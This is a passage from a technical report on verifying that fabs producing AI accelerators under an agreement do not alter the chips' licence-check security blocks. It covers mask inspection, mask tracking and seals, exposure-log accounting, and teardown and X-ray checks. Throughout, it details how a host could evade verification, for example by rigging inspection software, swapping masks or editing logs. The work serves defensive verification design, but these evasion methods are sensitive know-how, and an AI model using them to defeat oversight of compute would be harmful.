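Extra scans also carry some risk for the plate. Juschkin and colleagues estimate that one KLA machine adds fewer than 0.1 particles per scan, which could still mean up to eight particles over a set of eighty masks. EUV light can also heat and damage the mirror coating. The group's design target is to lose less than 0.1 per cent of the coating's reflectivity over 25 inspections. A host could fairly ask for a limit on repeat scans of the same plate.

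### A faithful copy of the wrong file

A mask shop's own inspection compares the plate with the file used to write it, so it cannot catch a plate written faithfully from an altered file. More sensitive inspection can reveal dust or a badly written edge, but inspectors can find a deliberate change only by comparing the plate with the registered design.

Finished masks must be compared with the registered mask data. Just before the comparison, the inspector should check that data against its stored hash on a computer that the verifier controls. The file sent to the mask writer would be the wrong reference, because mask shops often adjust it to compensate for errors in their own writing and etching, and a good plate matches the data from before those adjustments.

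The inspection machine's settings also need approval. Operators can reduce its sensitivity in areas where small flaws do no harm, which saves time and avoids false alarms. A host could also reduce it over every security block to hide changes there.

Even a good mask produces some alarms. The KLA managers described the production standard as fewer than 100 false or harmless detections per mask, so a set of eighty masks could give inspectors nearly 8,000 places to check. Ten thousand altered blocks would be obvious, but a cut in a single wire that enabled all the blocks would be one alarm among dozens on its mask, and a busy inspector might accept the host's explanation that it was a harmless flaw.

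### One altered mask in eighty

A host could remove a feature by changing only part of the mask set. In Petrie's design, replacing the authoriser's public key with the host's own could take one new mask if all the key's bits are on one layer, or two if the fab splits that layer across two masks. The other 78 or 79 masks would still match the register.

Changes to the wiring can be just as small. Chip companies often leave spare gates and optional connections in a design so that they can fix a fault or make a second version of a product by changing one or two masks. A dishonest host could plan a design this way, register one version and hide the alternative mask. It could also change a mask that controls doping, which adds impurities to the silicon, and so leave a transistor permanently on or off without changing the wiring.

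If m of N masks are altered and an inspector picks k at random, the chance of picking at least one altered mask is

P = 1 − C(N−m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k masks from N. With one altered mask, this reduces to k/N, so inspecting ten masks out of eighty gives 12.5 per cent. With five altered masks, the chance of missing them all is (70/80) × (69/79) × (68/78) × (67/77) × (66/76), which leaves about a 50 per cent chance of finding at least one.

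| Masks inspected | Time at 5 hours each | One altered | Three altered | Five altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 hours | 12.5% | 33% | 50% |
| 20 | 100 hours | 25% | 58% | 77% |
| 40 | 200 hours | 50% | 88% | 97% |
| 80 | 400 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The inspector would have to examine 76 of the eighty masks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single altered one. All these figures also assume that the altered mask is on the shelf when the inspector chooses which to examine. A host that showed the approved mask and printed with another would pass every time, so inspectors need a way to stop anyone swapping a mask after they have examined it.

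### Choosing the masks that carry the feature

Inspectors can do better than random sampling, because reviewers who have the registered layout can work out which masks matter. For each security block, software can trace the transistors, the key, the connections to the circuit the block controls, and any nearby power wire that could hold the block's output at "allowed". The reviewers then list every mask for which changing that mask alone could defeat the security feature.

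If there are thirty such masks, inspecting all of them would take 150 hours, just over six days, and would catch any of these single-mask changes. Inspecting ten of the thirty at random would catch one altered mask a third of the time. Because a host might still combine changes on several of the remaining fifty masks, inspectors could check a few of those at random on each visit.

An agreement could shorten the list by requiring each block and its connections to stay within the lowest few levels of wiring. Designers would lose some freedom to route other wires there, and the host could reasonably ask for fewer inspections in return.

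Inspectors could also use electron beams to examine just the security blocks more closely. Petrie's blocks probably cover about 0.5 per cent of the pattern, in line with their share of the transistors. Electron-beam inspection was once 100 to 1,000 times slower than optical inspection, but imaging such a small part of the mask would make up for much of that difference. Inspectors could then tell whether the blocks were intact, but they would have to scan the whole mask to rule out a path around them.

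### Who controls the machine

The obvious inspection machine to use belongs to the host's mask shop, and the host's engineers would have years to study it. They could make a small change to its software that deletes any alarm at chosen coordinates. Newer methods could be tampered with in other ways. *Actinic patterned mask die-to-database inspection for High-NA EUV lithography* (Todoroki, Hanamoto et al., 2024) describes using a machine-learning model to generate the reference image, which reduces the effect of rough edges. The host could retrain such a model to generate the altered shapes where the registered file has the approved ones, and the comparison would then not detect the change.

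A verifier could compare the mask images with the registered design using its own computer and software instead of the inspection machine's. Huang and colleagues exported complete mask images to TSMC's own computers and developed a die-to-database method there. But the verifier's images would still come from the host's camera, which the host could program to replace each altered area with an image that matches the registered design.

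Test plates with deliberate flaws, which toolmakers use to measure sensitivity, would reveal a broken machine but not necessarily a rigged one, which could work normally until it detected the host's altered plate. A second microscope belonging to the verifier would be a better check. After the main scan, inspectors would choose a hundred security blocks at random and photograph them directly. By Petrie's transistor count, a block would be a square about 80 micrometres wide on the mask, so the pictures would cover about a twenty-thousandth of the pattern. If the host had altered every block and faked the scan, any one of the pictures would reveal the alteration.

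If the verifier brought the main machine instead, the host would worry that it was secretly storing the design or damaging the plates. The manufacturer's nationality would also matter, since China might not trust KLA (American) or Lasertec (Japanese) to inspect every mask in SMIC's shop.

Arms control experts have suggested that two sides sharing such equipment obtain several identical copies, choose one at random for use, and each take another copy apart to look for hidden functions. Mask inspection machines probably cost tens of millions of dollars each, though, and KLA and Lasertec would have to open their software to foreign governments. Using the method only for the comparison computer and the second microscope would be much cheaper. The host could still tamper with the main machine, but the hundred direct pictures would limit what it could gain.

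### What a plate gives away

An image of a whole mask shows the layout of one layer. A rival with images of all eighty masks could rebuild the circuit using the same extraction software that reviewers use, then copy the design or search it for weaknesses to exploit in finished chips.

The masks also contain the fab's proprietary knowledge. Comparing a mask with its layout would show how the OPC software adjusted each corner and where it placed the thin assist features. A chip provides billions of these examples, enough to help a competitor tune its own software. A Chinese fab's masks would also show how it divides a dense layer among several DUV exposures, and the test patterns between chips would show what its engineers measure. The masks would not reveal the etch chemistry or the temperatures and times of the other steps.

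Inspecting only the security blocks would reveal much less. If both sides had designed the blocks together, the host would reveal only the OPC applied to a circuit the verifier already had.

### A red or green light

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, because a detailed measurement of a warhead would reveal how to build one. Their proposed solution is an information barrier, a sealed system that makes the measurement, compares the result with an agreed standard and displays only pass or fail. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype together.

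For masks, the procedure might work as follows:

1. The two sides agree on what counts as a failure, such as any missing or added shape above a certain size.
2. A sealed computer loads the registered mask data and checks its hash.
3. The inspection machine scans the plate and sends the images to the computer through a link that carries data in one direction.
4. The computer compares the images with the data, shows a green or red light, and erases everything else.

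A single pass/fail light reveals at most one bit per mask, or eighty bits for a set of eighty masks. The difference image would have to stay inside the computer. It is nearly blank for a mask that matches the registered design, but small mismatches collect along the edges of shapes and would trace a faint outline of the design.

A red light does not necessarily mean cheating, since dust or a poor repair could also cause one. The computer could then show both sides a small window around the fault, perhaps two micrometres wide on the mask. Each window would reveal a few of the host's secret shapes, and the agreement could cap the number of windows allowed before the plate had to be remade.

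Testing the computer with spoiled files would not rule out tampering, because a rigged computer could recognise the registered file by its hash and show green whatever the plate looked like. Both sides would therefore need to build and check the computer together, or use the random selection of identical copies.

Masks are easier to verify than warheads in one respect, because inspectors can compare them with a design file that reviewers have already examined. An inspector who compares one warhead with another must first establish that the reference warhead is genuine. But mask inspection equipment is far more complicated than the information barriers used for warheads, whose designers keep the electronics simple so that both sides can understand every part. A mask inspection machine is a large commercial product that records tens of terabytes per plate.

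Commercial machines already compare whole masks with data files, including masks that carry a single chip, and TSMC has shown that the comparison can run on a separate computer. There seems to be no published trial in which engineers altered a mask and tried to get it past such an inspection, and no published trial of an information barrier for masks. A trial would not need advanced masks, and two teams could run one with a 28 nm-class set. One team would alter a few masks and rig the inspection software, while the other would have only the registered data and a light that showed green or red. The trial would show how often small changes go undetected, how many unaltered masks fail, and whether a sealed computer can keep up with the scanner's images.

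## Sealing masks and tracking their use in the fab

Inspecting a mask shows what it would print, but the fab could load a different mask an hour later. So inspectors need to track the approved masks between visits and know which mask printed which wafers. Fabs already do much of this, because a wrong or dirty mask can spoil thousands of wafers. But their tracking systems belong to the host and identify a mask only by its label.

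### How a mask reaches the scanner

A mask has an identification code, usually a barcode, in the margin outside the circuit pattern. It travels in a closed carrier called a pod, which has its own barcode or radio tag. Between uses, the pods sit in a stocker, an automated storage cabinet. Silicon Saxony, a German industry association, describes a stocker with up to 3,000 slots, enough for 37 sets of eighty masks. It also describes a mobile robot that carries pods to the machines.

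When wafers are ready for a layer, the fab's software finds the mask for that layer. The patent *Method and apparatus for routing dispatching and routing reticles* describes software that checks whether the mask is already at the scanner and, if not, orders its delivery from the stocker. Another patent, *Reticle management system*, describes a central database that collects the records of every stocker. Handling machines also read the labels. Brooks' product page *Reticle Handling* lists one that moves masks between shipping boxes and scanner boxes and reads the codes on both the mask and the box.

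SEMI's *Specification for Reticle and Pod Management (RPMS)* standardises how scanners, stockers and inspection machines exchange information about masks and their pods with the fab's central computer. It covers checking the identity of pods and masks, moving masks in and out of a scanner's internal storage, and tracking each mask's use. SEMI published it in 2001 and reapproved it in 2023, so a verifier could request exposure logs in terms that fab software already uses.

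*ASML 5500*, an instruction page from a university lab at UCSB, shows how an older scanner checks a mask's identity. If a user mistypes the mask's code, the job stops with the message "Reticle Not Present", and the user copies the correct code from the machine's list. The scanner also uses alignment marks to position the mask, and many models check for dust. None of these steps compares the pattern with a design, so if a host put an approved mask's barcode on an altered plate, the plate would pass all of them and the exposure log would look normal.

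Masks also leave the production area for cleaning and requalification, the inspection that decides whether a mask can go back into use. For EUV masks, KLA describes two kinds of check: scanning the mask after several production cycles, and looking for repeated defects on freshly exposed wafers. The host could swap the mask on any of these trips, but the verifier could also compare the new scan with the images from the original inspection.

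### Why honest fabs keep spare copies

*Duplicate Reticles Management System* (Kyaw, Taylor and Fakhoury, 2023) describes how GlobalFoundries introduced duplicate masks at its Fab 8 in New York State. A second copy keeps production going if the first is damaged or away for repair or cleaning, and it lets two scanners print the same layer at once. The automated transport system sometimes sent both copies to the same scanner, which prevented this parallel printing. GlobalFoundries therefore assigned each copy to half of the scanners, and its production software blocked it from the other half.

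A verifier could use the same arrangement. If each mask copy may run on only ten named scanners, the fab would have to explain any record of it on another scanner. The software could also keep an honest fab from mixing old and new masks after a revision, but a dishonest fab could remove a block as easily as it set one.

Masks wear out too. DUV light slowly grows crystals, called haze, on a mask's surface, and each cleaning shortens the mask's life. *A New Solution For Reticle Haze Prevention*, a case study by the mask-pod maker Entegris, reports that the Taiwanese chipmaker Inotera sometimes had to buy duplicate sets for this reason. Inotera wanted a new mask to print 20,000 wafers before cleaning. After a trial of pods filled with very dry, clean air, it raised the target to 70,000. Entegris was promoting its product, but the figures indicate roughly how many wafers a fab might aim to print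 before cleaning a new mask.

EUV masks wear out faster than optical masks. Chen's blog post *Mask Contamination*, which draws on conference papers, assumes that an EUV mask is cleaned every 20,000 wafers, or about every two weeks, and lasts ten cleanings. At that rate, a busy fab would replace each EUV mask about twice a year, while optical masks last roughly five times as long. The estimate is uncertain, since engineers have cleaned a test mask 33 times with little loss of quality. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change*, the lithography consultant Harry Levinson also points to the high cost of maintaining and replacing EUV masks.

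A second set is therefore normal, but the verifier can ask whether the number of copies fits the production volume. At 200 wafers an hour, one scanner can print one layer on 10,000 wafers in 50 hours. Under Inotera's original target, a mask could print all 10,000 before its first cleaning. A run of that size would justify a second copy as insurance against damage, though not because of wear, and five copies of every mask would be hard to explain.

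An agreement could allow two copies per layer, and more as production grows, and register each copy as a separate plate. Inspecting 160 plates at five hours each would take one machine about 33 days. Replacements need the same inspection, because a host could report a mask as damaged and bring in an altered plate under the same name.

### Marks that the host cannot copy

The mask writer that draws the circuit can also draw the barcode, so a host can put the same barcode on any number of plates. A verifier therefore needs a mark that not even the mask shop that made the plate can reproduce.

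In the last years of the Cold War, Sandia National Laboratories in the US developed a tag of this kind for missiles, a patch of clear resin containing tiny reflective flakes. The flakes settled at random, so each patch had a different pattern of glints. On a mask, the resin might not survive the acids used for cleaning, and it could shed particles.

The plate's own irregularities might work better. The roughness of the line edges differs between two plates even when the same machine wrote them from the same file. Inspectors could photograph ten small areas at high magnification during the first inspection and again later. Cleaning changes the edges a little, so inspectors would need new photographs after each cleaning, with a camera watching the plate throughout. No one seems to have published a test of this method for arms control, and a trial would have to establish how much wear it tolerates.

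Such a check would take minutes, whereas a full scan takes hours. Suppose a host hid an undeclared set of eighty masks under false labels in a stocker with 3,000 full slots. If inspectors opened 100 pods at random and checked each plate against its photographs, they would have a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one hidden mask. If the host had hidden only three replacement masks, the chance would be about 10 per cent.

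### Seals and cameras

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses seals and cameras to learn whether anyone has touched nuclear material since the last inspection. Its traditional metal seal is a small cup with random marks inside, which staff photograph before issuing it. An inspector loops a wire through a lid or door and closes the cup over the wire's ends. An inspector later cuts the wire and returns the seal to headquarters, where staff compare the marks with the photographs. Newer seals use a loop of optical fibre, and some electronic versions record the time of every opening. The agency's cameras sit in tamper-resistant housings and take pictures at intervals or when something moves.

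The value of a seal depends on how hard it is to open and reclose without leaving a trace, since no seal can keep a determined host out. Starting in the 1990s, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested more than 200 types of commercial and government seals and found ways to defeat all of them, often within minutes and with cheap tools. Better inspection procedures would have caught many of these attacks.

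States have also openly disabled monitoring. In December 2002 North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and disabled its cameras at the Yongbyon nuclear site, then expelled the inspectors. The agency knew at once but could not intervene, and North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006. In 2021, after an attack on an Iranian workshop that made centrifuge parts, the IAEA found one of its cameras destroyed and the stored data missing. Iran removed 27 more cameras in 2022, and inspectors could no longer be sure how many centrifuges it had made.

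The lack of any known large diversion from declared sites is reassuring, but Baker notes that Iraq planned one. After invading Kuwait, Iraq meant to take uranium from a reactor under IAEA safeguards. It gave up only because bombing had destroyed other equipment it needed, so the plan never tested whether monitoring would catch the diversion.

A fab that expelled its inspectors would give less warning than North Korea did when it expelled its nuclear inspectors. The fab could start printing altered wafers the same day and have chips in about three months, or sooner if it had kept half-finished wafers in reserve.

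One-use seals do not suit masks in daily production. A busy mask might leave its pod several times a day, and Entegris expects a pod to be opened thousands of times over its life. Working masks would need electronic seals that record each opening, and inspectors could compare those records with the scanner's schedule. One-use seals would work for spares, older revisions and masks awaiting destruction, whose pods can stay closed for months.

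EUV masks are harder to seal. SEMI's *Specification for Mechanical Features of EUV Pod for 150 mm EUVL Reticles* describes an inner pod, which protects the mask from particles, inside an outer pod. The inner pod goes into the scanner's vacuum, so a seal on it must not release gas or dust. Sealing the outer pod is easier, but that seal no longer protects the mask once the inner pod is removed.

Cameras could watch the stocker's doors, the cleaning area and the route to the scanners. They would show pods moving but not the circuit patterns. If a camera failed or a seal broke, inspectors would have to check the affected plates again. Scanning one full set could take 400 hours, so the agreement should let inspectors start with the quicker photograph check and fully scan only the plates that fail it.

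### Getting rid of old masks

A retired mask can still print chips, so the verifier could ask for its destruction. Baker's scheme for chips suggests a method, in which inspectors watch an agreed procedure and unattended cameras serve as a backup. His alternative is to store the chips until they are obsolete. Storage would work less well for masks, because a three-year-old accelerator design might still be very useful to a government that cannot buy newer chips.

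The inspectors should first check the plate against its photographs, since the host could otherwise destroy a blank or a copy instead. The fab would then strip the patterned film and crush the glass. This would also protect the host's secrets, because nobody could recover the layout from the pieces.

Fabs sometimes keep old masks for years to make replacement parts for customers. In those cases the mask could stay in a sealed pod, and the host would tell the verifier before opening it. The same rules should apply to rejected plates at the mask shop.

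### Accounting for 60,000 extra exposures

An exposure log records which mask a scanner used on which wafers, and when. Suppose a fab declares 10,000 wafers of an accelerator, with sixty chips on each. Every wafer passes under every mask in the set, so each mask pattern should account for

60 × 10,000 = 600,000 exposures

counting all copies together. If the fab secretly prints another 1,000 wafers, each layer needs another 60,000 exposures. The host has to hide them or assign them to another mask.

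Honest counts are never exact. Engineers strip the resist and expose a wafer again when a layer comes out badly, and they use test wafers to set up the machines. Inspectors would expect

E = F × W × (1 + r) + T

where F is the number of fields per wafer, W is the number of declared wafers, r is the share that the fab re-exposes and T is the number of test exposures. With r at 2 per cent, each layer would show about 612,000 exposures plus the tests. The extra 60,000 would stand out, but 200 secret wafers would add only 12,000, the same as a normal amount of re-exposure. Those wafers could yield up to 12,000 accelerators.

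Comparing layers gives a tighter limit, because a complete wafer must pass through all of them. If the fab re-exposed 4 per cent of wafers on one difficult layer but only 0.5 per cent on an easy one, the easy layer would show 603,000 exposures, enough for at most 10,050 wafers. The fab could not have made 200 extra wafers unless it had recorded some of their exposures elsewhere.

The pattern across layers can also reveal a partial set. Suppose the host prints the 1,000 secret wafers with 77 approved masks and three altered ones, numbers 31 to 33. An honest log would read as follows, leaving out re-exposures and tests:

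| Masks | Exposures from declared wafers | Exposures from secret wafers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 approved masks shared by both runs | 600,000 each | 60,000 each | 660,000 each |
| Approved masks 31 to 33 | 600,000 each | None | 600,000 each |
| Altered masks 31 to 33 | None | 60,000 each | 60,000 each |

The host might claim that it had scrapped the extra 1,000 wafers, but this would be inconsistent with the counts, because wafers scrapped at layer 31 would not reappear at layer 34. A careful host would therefore print the approved barcodes on the altered masks, so that every total is 660,000, and claim that it had scrapped the wafers after the last layer. Inspectors could ask to see the 1,000 scrapped wafers.

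The log can't reveal the use of altered masks if the host stays within its declared wafer total. If 1,000 of the 10,000 declared wafers were made with altered masks carrying approved barcodes, the log would still show the expected 600,000 exposures for every layer. Inspectors would have to identify the physical plate at the scanner or find the altered circuit in the finished chips.

### If the host can edit the log

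These calculations assume that the entries are true. A host that controls the software could delete the secret run or record it as a phone chip run, and change the stocker records to match. Because the secret run involves 80,000 passes through a scanner, the host would need a program to make the edits. At 200 wafers an hour, the run would also use 400 hours of machine time, or twenty hours on each of twenty scanners, which the fab could record as maintenance.

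Cryptographic commitments would stop the host from changing exposure log entries later. Cankaya proposes in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that TSMC publish a single hash of its chip identification records whenever it adds a batch. The fab could similarly send the verifier a new hash of the exposure log every hour.

The hash does not guarantee that the original entry was true. Cankaya considers fraud at that stage far-fetched, because TSMC would have had to make secret chips before governments wanted them. That is a fair argument about past production, but a host that plans to cheat on an agreement could enter false data from the first day. Hourly hashes would still force it to commit to that data before it knew which wafers the inspectors would ask about.

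The verifier needs its own measurements to test that account. It could get some from the companies that supply scanner lasers, since the lasers count their pulses and have parts that wear out after a known number. If each exposure takes 300 pulses, the secret run would use about 1.4 billion, which might be only one or two per cent of the total in a fab that prints many products. The count also can't show which mask was in the scanner, and export controls may keep the suppliers' engineers out of the Chinese fabs that matter most.

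An independent sensor at each scanner would be more useful. Baker suggests measuring production with instruments on the chip-making machines or their power supplies. The stage that holds the mask sweeps across once for each exposure, so a vibration or magnetic sensor outside the machine might count the sweeps. There seems to be no published test of this. A passive sensor on the floor would be unlikely to disturb the process, but the fab might worry about what else it records.

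The counter, combined with a reader that photographs each plate as it enters the scanner, would allow a direct check of the fab's log. Suppose the reader records a plate going in at 14:00 and coming out at 15:00, and the counter records 12,000 sweeps. At 60 exposures per wafer, the log should show 200 wafers for that hour. If it shows 150, then 3,000 exposures are unaccounted for.

Scanners can hold several masks, so an engineer could insert an undeclared plate through a service door, and its exposures could be logged under an approved mask in the same scanner. Cameras would have to cover the service doors, and inspectors would need the right to demand, without warning, that a scanner unload every plate. The IAEA's strongest agreements let inspectors carry out some checks with two hours' notice, down from 24, according to Baker. A host could remove a mask from a scanner in minutes, so surprise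 checks would require inspectors who are already in the building.

### What a working fab could tolerate

Inotera tried a version of dry-air pods that treated the pods intermittently. Entegris reports that it was impractical because it took too much of the storage robot's time and slowed production. A mask-tracking scheme that sent every mask to a separate checking station would have the same problem.

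Fabs usually process wafers in lots of 25, so 10,000 wafers make 400 lots. If each lot needed a separate delivery of each of eighty masks, there would be 32,000 deliveries, though fabs group lots to avoid changing masks, which would lower the total. An extra minute for each of the 32,000 deliveries would add 533 hours. At 200 wafers an hour, a scanner exposes a lot in about seven and a half minutes, so waiting an extra minute per lot would cut its output by around 12 per cent. The reader should therefore take its photographs while the scanner is still printing the previous lot.

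In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, Fujimura of the software company D2S recalls that some designs used over 100 masks before EUV arrived, so a fab without EUV might have to track that many. Tracking could begin with the thirty or so masks that inspectors would scan first, with random checks of the rest.

Spare masks can reduce the disruption. If a mask breaks at night, a fab will not want to wait for inspectors to approve another. If they have already inspected a spare and sealed it in its pod, the fab can open the pod immediately, and the electronic seal will record the time. The verifier would have a reason to encourage honest fabs to order spares in advance.

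The exposure data would also reveal production volumes, and the re-exposure rate would give some indication of how well the process works. Inspectors would need totals for the fab's other products too, because otherwise the host could record secret wafers as one of those products. A foundry's customers would object to disclosing those figures to a foreign government. To limit the disclosure, the fab could replace product names with code numbers and commit to the full log, then reveal only the entries that inspectors choose at random.

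A fab could also print accelerators only on certain scanners and keep other products off them. Inspectors would have fewer machines to watch and would learn little about other customers. The fab would lose flexibility, because a dedicated scanner may stand idle while wafers wait elsewhere. Dedicated scanners would be most practical for a large fab that makes accelerators all year. For a small fab that makes them a few weeks at a time, putting readers on all its scanners might cost less than leaving some idle.

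## Checking finished chips against the registered masks

A host that prints with altered masks under approved barcodes, and stays within its declared number of wafers, can keep an exposure log with no visible errors, but the altered circuit is still on the chips. Inspectors who take a chip apart and compare it with the registered layout can find the change without trusting the mask shop or the fab's records. The main obstacle is time, because an accelerator has tens of billions of transistors and the microscopes that can resolve them image only a very small area at a time.

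### How a laboratory takes a chip apart

To delayer a chip, a technician removes it from its package and grinds or etches away one layer at a time. After each step, a scanning electron microscope sweeps a beam of electrons over the exposed surface and builds a picture from the electrons that come back. Each picture covers a tiny patch, so software joins thousands of them into a map of the layer, aligns the map with the layout file, and compares the two.

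Inspectors should compare a mask with the mask data but a finished chip with the layout, because the distortions that OPC adds to a mask are meant to disappear in printing. Each finished layer also combines the patterns of all the masks used to print it. If a wire is missing, inspectors know which layer is wrong and can narrow the fault to two or three masks, which they can then ask to see.

The American defence industry calls this comparison equivalence checking. *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), a white paper from the National Defense Industrial Association, defines it as comparing the tape-out database with the fabricated device. The group was looking for ways to use commercial fabs because the Pentagon had no accredited foundry for its most advanced chips.

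*ZTEE*, an article from the blockchain research company Flashbots, points out that every chip may carry the same change. Comparing finished chips with one another would therefore not be enough, and comparing neighbouring chips on a mask is not enough for the same reason.

Tracing the wires is a separate job from checking the transistors. Ordinary design software expects a layout to contain transistors, but a layout rebuilt from microscope pictures of the wiring has none. *Comparing Circuit Connectivity Between All-Metal GDS Layouts* (Harris, Larson and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories) extends commercial tools to compare the connections in two layouts that contain only metal. A verifier would need something similar to find a wire that holds the result of a licence check at "allowed".

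A teardown also can't show whether somebody copied a chip's secret key. Flashbots describes a common practice in which a company generates the key outside the chip and then writes it in, so the company can keep a copy without leaving any trace in the silicon. A chip that generates its own key after inspection avoids this problem if its random number generator is sound.

### A blind test on four chips

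The best-known public test of this kind of inspection is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, which used four chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm generations. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Moos had designed the chips for his doctoral research, so the team already had both the chips and their design files. The team could not alter finished chips, so Moos edited the design files instead, which produced the same mismatch between chips and files in reverse. Another group then had to find the changes without knowing where to look.

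Each file received ten changes at random positions. In four places, the chip had a working logic cell (a small ready-made block of transistors, such as a NAND gate) where the edited file showed only filler. In the other six, it had a different cell from the one in the file. The searchers milled and etched away the silicon from underneath to expose the lowest layer, photographed it, and compared each cell with a reference picture of its type.

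The team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. There were also 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Dust or debris caused 161 of the false alarms. Ruhr University Bochum quotes Becker, one of the team's leaders, as saying that microscopes designed for imaging chips could do better.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same pictures in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* and found all 24 replaced cells at 28 nm, including the three that the earlier team had missed. They located the vias in each cell, which are the small vertical connections to the wiring above. For each cell type, they averaged fifty examples to reduce noise, then checked whether any other type fit a cell better than the one named in the layout.

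| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area photographed | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Time at the microscope | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Added cells found, 2023 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found, 2023 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells, 2023 | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
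| Replaced cells found, 2026 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells, 2026 | 30 | Over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The 65 nm pictures contained bright spots that the newer software mistook for vias, which explains the many false alarms there. Its performance therefore depends heavily on picture quality. Dorschel and colleagues ran the whole comparison on a laptop and estimate that manual review takes two to four hours per chip.

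These results are encouraging for a verifier, but the test was easier than a treaty inspection would be. The red team chose its changes at random, while a host would choose changes that are hard to see. Dorschel and colleagues found that a few cells with different functions look the same in such pictures, so an agreement could keep those cells out of the security blocks. They also limit their attacker to swapping standard cells, because they think no practical defence exists against a foundry with unrestricted control of production. A state that owns its fab comes close to having that control.

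Mask inspection would cover part of the gap. For example, ordinary microscope pictures may not show a change in doping, but a host that wanted to change the doping of selected transistors on every chip would need to alter a mask, and an inspector could find the alteration there.

The 2023 test also examined only the lowest layer. If a host had changed only the wiring above the transistors, the searchers would have seen a perfect match. A verifier would have to photograph the wiring layers too, or at least the ones that carry the security blocks' connections.

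### Scaling up to an accelerator

At 28 nm, the 2023 team needed about 37 microscope hours per square millimetre. At that rate, photographing one layer of an 814 square millimetre H100 would take about 30,000 hours, or three and a half years of continuous work on one microscope. The H100's features are also much smaller, so the pictures would need finer detail.

The number of false alarms would grow with the area checked. At the 28 nm rate from 2023, an accelerator chip with two billion logic cells would produce nearly half a million false alarms. Photographing the same spots on a second chip would rule out most of those caused by dust, but cells that the software confuses with each other would still cause false alarms on both chips.

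*ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing*, a 2021 patent application by Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues from the University of Southern California, gives a much faster baseline of one second for a square ten micrometres wide. At that speed, photographing one layer of an H100 would take 94 days. A microscope with 91 parallel beams would be about ninety times faster and could photograph the layer in 25 hours. If the chip had forty patterned layers, photographing all of them with that microscope would take about six weeks.

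Jacob and colleagues estimate that neural networks could speed this up further. One network sharpens coarse pictures, which they count as a fourfold gain, and another fills in the quarter of the area that the microscope skips. They estimate that imaging an area three centimetres square would take 104 days with a single beam and 5.2 hours with all their methods combined.

The gains from neural networks are risky when someone may be hiding a change. A network that fills in missing areas predicts what a chip normally looks like, so it could draw the approved circuit over an altered one. A network that sharpens coarse images could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. For a treaty inspection, the ninetyfold gain from the extra beams is the one to rely on, because those beams image the chip itself.

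### Photographing wafers inside the fab

The patent's main idea is to photograph chips while the fab is making them. Jacob and colleagues consider masks the most vulnerable point in production, and they name two attacks, swapping a mask and adding one that prints extra shapes. Fabs already measure selected lines on wafers with electron microscopes to keep production on track. The inventors would extend these measurements to pictures of every layer.

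The procedure has four steps:

1. The fab photographs each layer after making it, before the next one covers it.
2. Software joins the pictures and removes the effects of OPC, to recover the layout that the fab appears to have printed.
3. It compares this layout with the designer's file, either as images or as a list of every logic cell and its position.
4. The customer accepts the wafer only if the two match.

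This check doesn't destroy any chips, and it could reveal an altered mask weeks before the wafer is finished. The inventors also expect it to add no cost to wafer processing, because foundries normally share in-line measurements with their customers.

The pictures come from the foundry, so a dishonest host could photograph an unaltered wafer and submit the pictures as those of an altered one. A verifier would therefore need its own microscope in the fab and the right to pull any wafer from the line. The microscope would be expensive, and the fab's operator would worry about contamination, so the agreement might have to allow for scrapping the wafers that inspectors touch. Scrapping thirty wafers from a run of 10,000 would reduce the host's output by 0.3 per cent.

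### X-rays at four nanometres

X-rays pass through a chip, so they can show its layers without removing them. The sharpest method is ptychography, in which a narrow beam moves across the sample in overlapping spots while a detector records how the sample scatters it. A computer reconstructs an image from the scattering patterns, so no lens is needed to form it. Repeating the scan at many angles gives a three-dimensional picture.

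Tiny beam movements previously blurred the result. In 2024, a group led by researchers at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute took a burst of short exposures at each spot instead of one long one, so that software could correct for the movement. This method, burst ptychography, reached a resolution of 4 nm on part of a commercial 7 nm-class chip and collected data 170 times faster than before. *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits*, an announcement from USC Viterbi, the engineering school that helped develop the method, presents it as a way to confirm that nobody has altered a chip.

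The sample was tiny. The instrument recorded about 14,000 resolution elements a second, and Fattaruso's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* gives the data collection time as 40 hours. These figures imply about two billion elements, equal in volume to a cube five micrometres on a side. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* says that advanced chips hold over 100 million transistors per square millimetre, so a piece that wide would contain roughly 2,500.

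An H100 has room for more than 30 million such pieces side by side. At 40 hours each, one instrument would need about 150,000 years to scan them all. Fattaruso reports that a brighter beam could in theory cut the 40 hours to one, which would reduce the total to about 3,700 years.

X-rays can image larger samples in coarser detail. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging*, from 2023, describes a scan of a 16 nm-class chip that covered 25 by 93 micrometres to a depth of about four micrometres. That area is about the size of six of the security blocks that Petrie proposes. The scan took 12.5 hours, and one step of the image reconstruction took 362 hours on eight graphics processors. X-rays could therefore check a few blocks on a chip that inspectors did not want to destroy, but they could not search the rest of the chip for a bypass.

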